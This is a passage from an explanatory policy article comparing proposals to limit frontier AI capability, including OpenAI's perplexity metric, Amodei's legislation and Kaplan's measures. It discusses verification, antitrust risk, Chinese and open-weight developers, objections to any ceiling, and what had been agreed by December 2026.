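| Altman and Brockman's moving limits | Developers | Unspecified | Frontier developers that agree | Unspecified |
| Amodei's legislation | Companies and official or licensed testers | Agencies and embedded evaluators | Frontier companies under American law | Regulators can block training, internal use or release |
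| Kaplan's set of measures | Developers and outside auditors | Embedded auditors | Developers that adopt it | Depends on the law or agreement that uses it |

OpenAI's two proposals leave the hardest questions unanswered. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* cites a Reuters report that Pachocki did not specify what the milestone would be, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* finds the same gaps in the later essay, which also gives governments no specific role.

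Without a penalty, the main deterrent would be that other developers would stop observing the limit once one broke it, which works only if they can detect the violation. A neutral evaluator could run every developer's base models on a secret collection of text and report the results in bits per byte. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, so this would modestly extend an existing arrangement. The evaluator would also need to know that each company had shown it every model.

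Verification is easier to require by law, but compliance can become a formality. Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports with independent audits, but can't see how to keep a determined company from gaming the reports. Amodei would keep companies liable for damage even if they complied with the rules, and let states pass stricter rules.

An agreement between competitors also carries an antitrust risk, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Kaplan describes the common limit as one each company could adopt individually, which may reduce that risk. Legislation would avoid the problem because the limit would be a legal requirement rather than an agreement between companies.

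### Developers outside the limit

None of these plans covers Chinese developers unless they choose to join, because neither American law nor an agreement among American companies would bind them. Amodei would combine domestic rules with stricter controls on chips and on remote access to data centres. He accepts that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic about the US acting alone. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They learn from American models' outputs, published methods and the knowledge that an approach works. If American companies stopped at a limit, Chinese companies might reach it in about half a year, but would then have to advance without American work to follow. The article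 predicts that restrictions on American companies' computing power or methods would shrink the US lead without eliminating it.

That leaves half a year or a little more to reach the monitoring milestone before a rival can cross the limit. Few people would be comfortable with that margin, and a larger lead might not make them feel safer. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She thinks "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against any slowdown.

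Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether open-weight developers would accept a shared cap. Their compliance would be the easiest to check if they publish the base model, because anyone could download it and measure its loss. But nobody could withdraw a model that broke the limit. Users could also add their own reinforcement learning to a model that obeyed it, and a limit on the original developer's pretraining would not stop them.

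### The case against any ceiling

A ceiling on capability prevents benefits as well as harms. If developers had agreed to stop at 0.80, OpenAI would not have had the model that solved long-standing mathematical problems, and defenders might have had weaker tools for finding flaws in their software. Slower medical research would harm people who are ill now. Supporters of a limit can answer that the same models brought a jump in hacking ability, and that the benefits are only delayed if developers reach the milestone. But if the companies define the milestone so strictly that nobody can meet it, the temporary limit becomes permanent.

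Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects to giving officials so much power. He says Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the regulators who could shut it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules and keep newcomers out.

The concern about regulators is strong, since an agency with discretion over thresholds could favour certain companies or yield to political pressure. Published thresholds, decisions open to challenge in court and evaluators from several organisations would reduce this danger but not remove it. The concern about newcomers applies less to a limit on capability than to expensive paperwork. Amodei's rules would exempt smaller companies, and followers could keep improving until they reached the limit while the leaders waited.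 But the limit would also stop a newcomer with a better idea from overtaking the leaders, and the newcomer would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor.

Others oppose Amodei's plan because it would permit too much. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a legal ban on AI that is too powerful to control. Their bill would not depend on a company's claim to have reached a monitoring milestone, but lawmakers would still need a way to recognise uncontrollable AI before anyone finished building it.

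### What had been agreed by early December 2026

No developer had accepted a numerical limit, and Congress had passed neither Amodei's thresholds nor his waiting period. The White House Accord commits six companies to work on common standards but sets no limit on capability. When Pachocki published his essay, The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* found no report of another developer agreeing to his proposal.

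The companies had begun to share data. Microsoft published its result and supported OpenAI's effort. Anthropic had just listed its shares, and Mowshowitz thought securities law might prevent it from responding before 14 December. But Kaplan published the company's loss curve on 4 December and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. The curve runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Anthropic used its own test data and units, so readers can compare only the shape of its curve with OpenAI's. Amodei also welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability.

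OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that developers should have to show better safety before they cross certain levels of capability. They had not settled what to measure, where to set the first level, or whether the companies or the law should decide.
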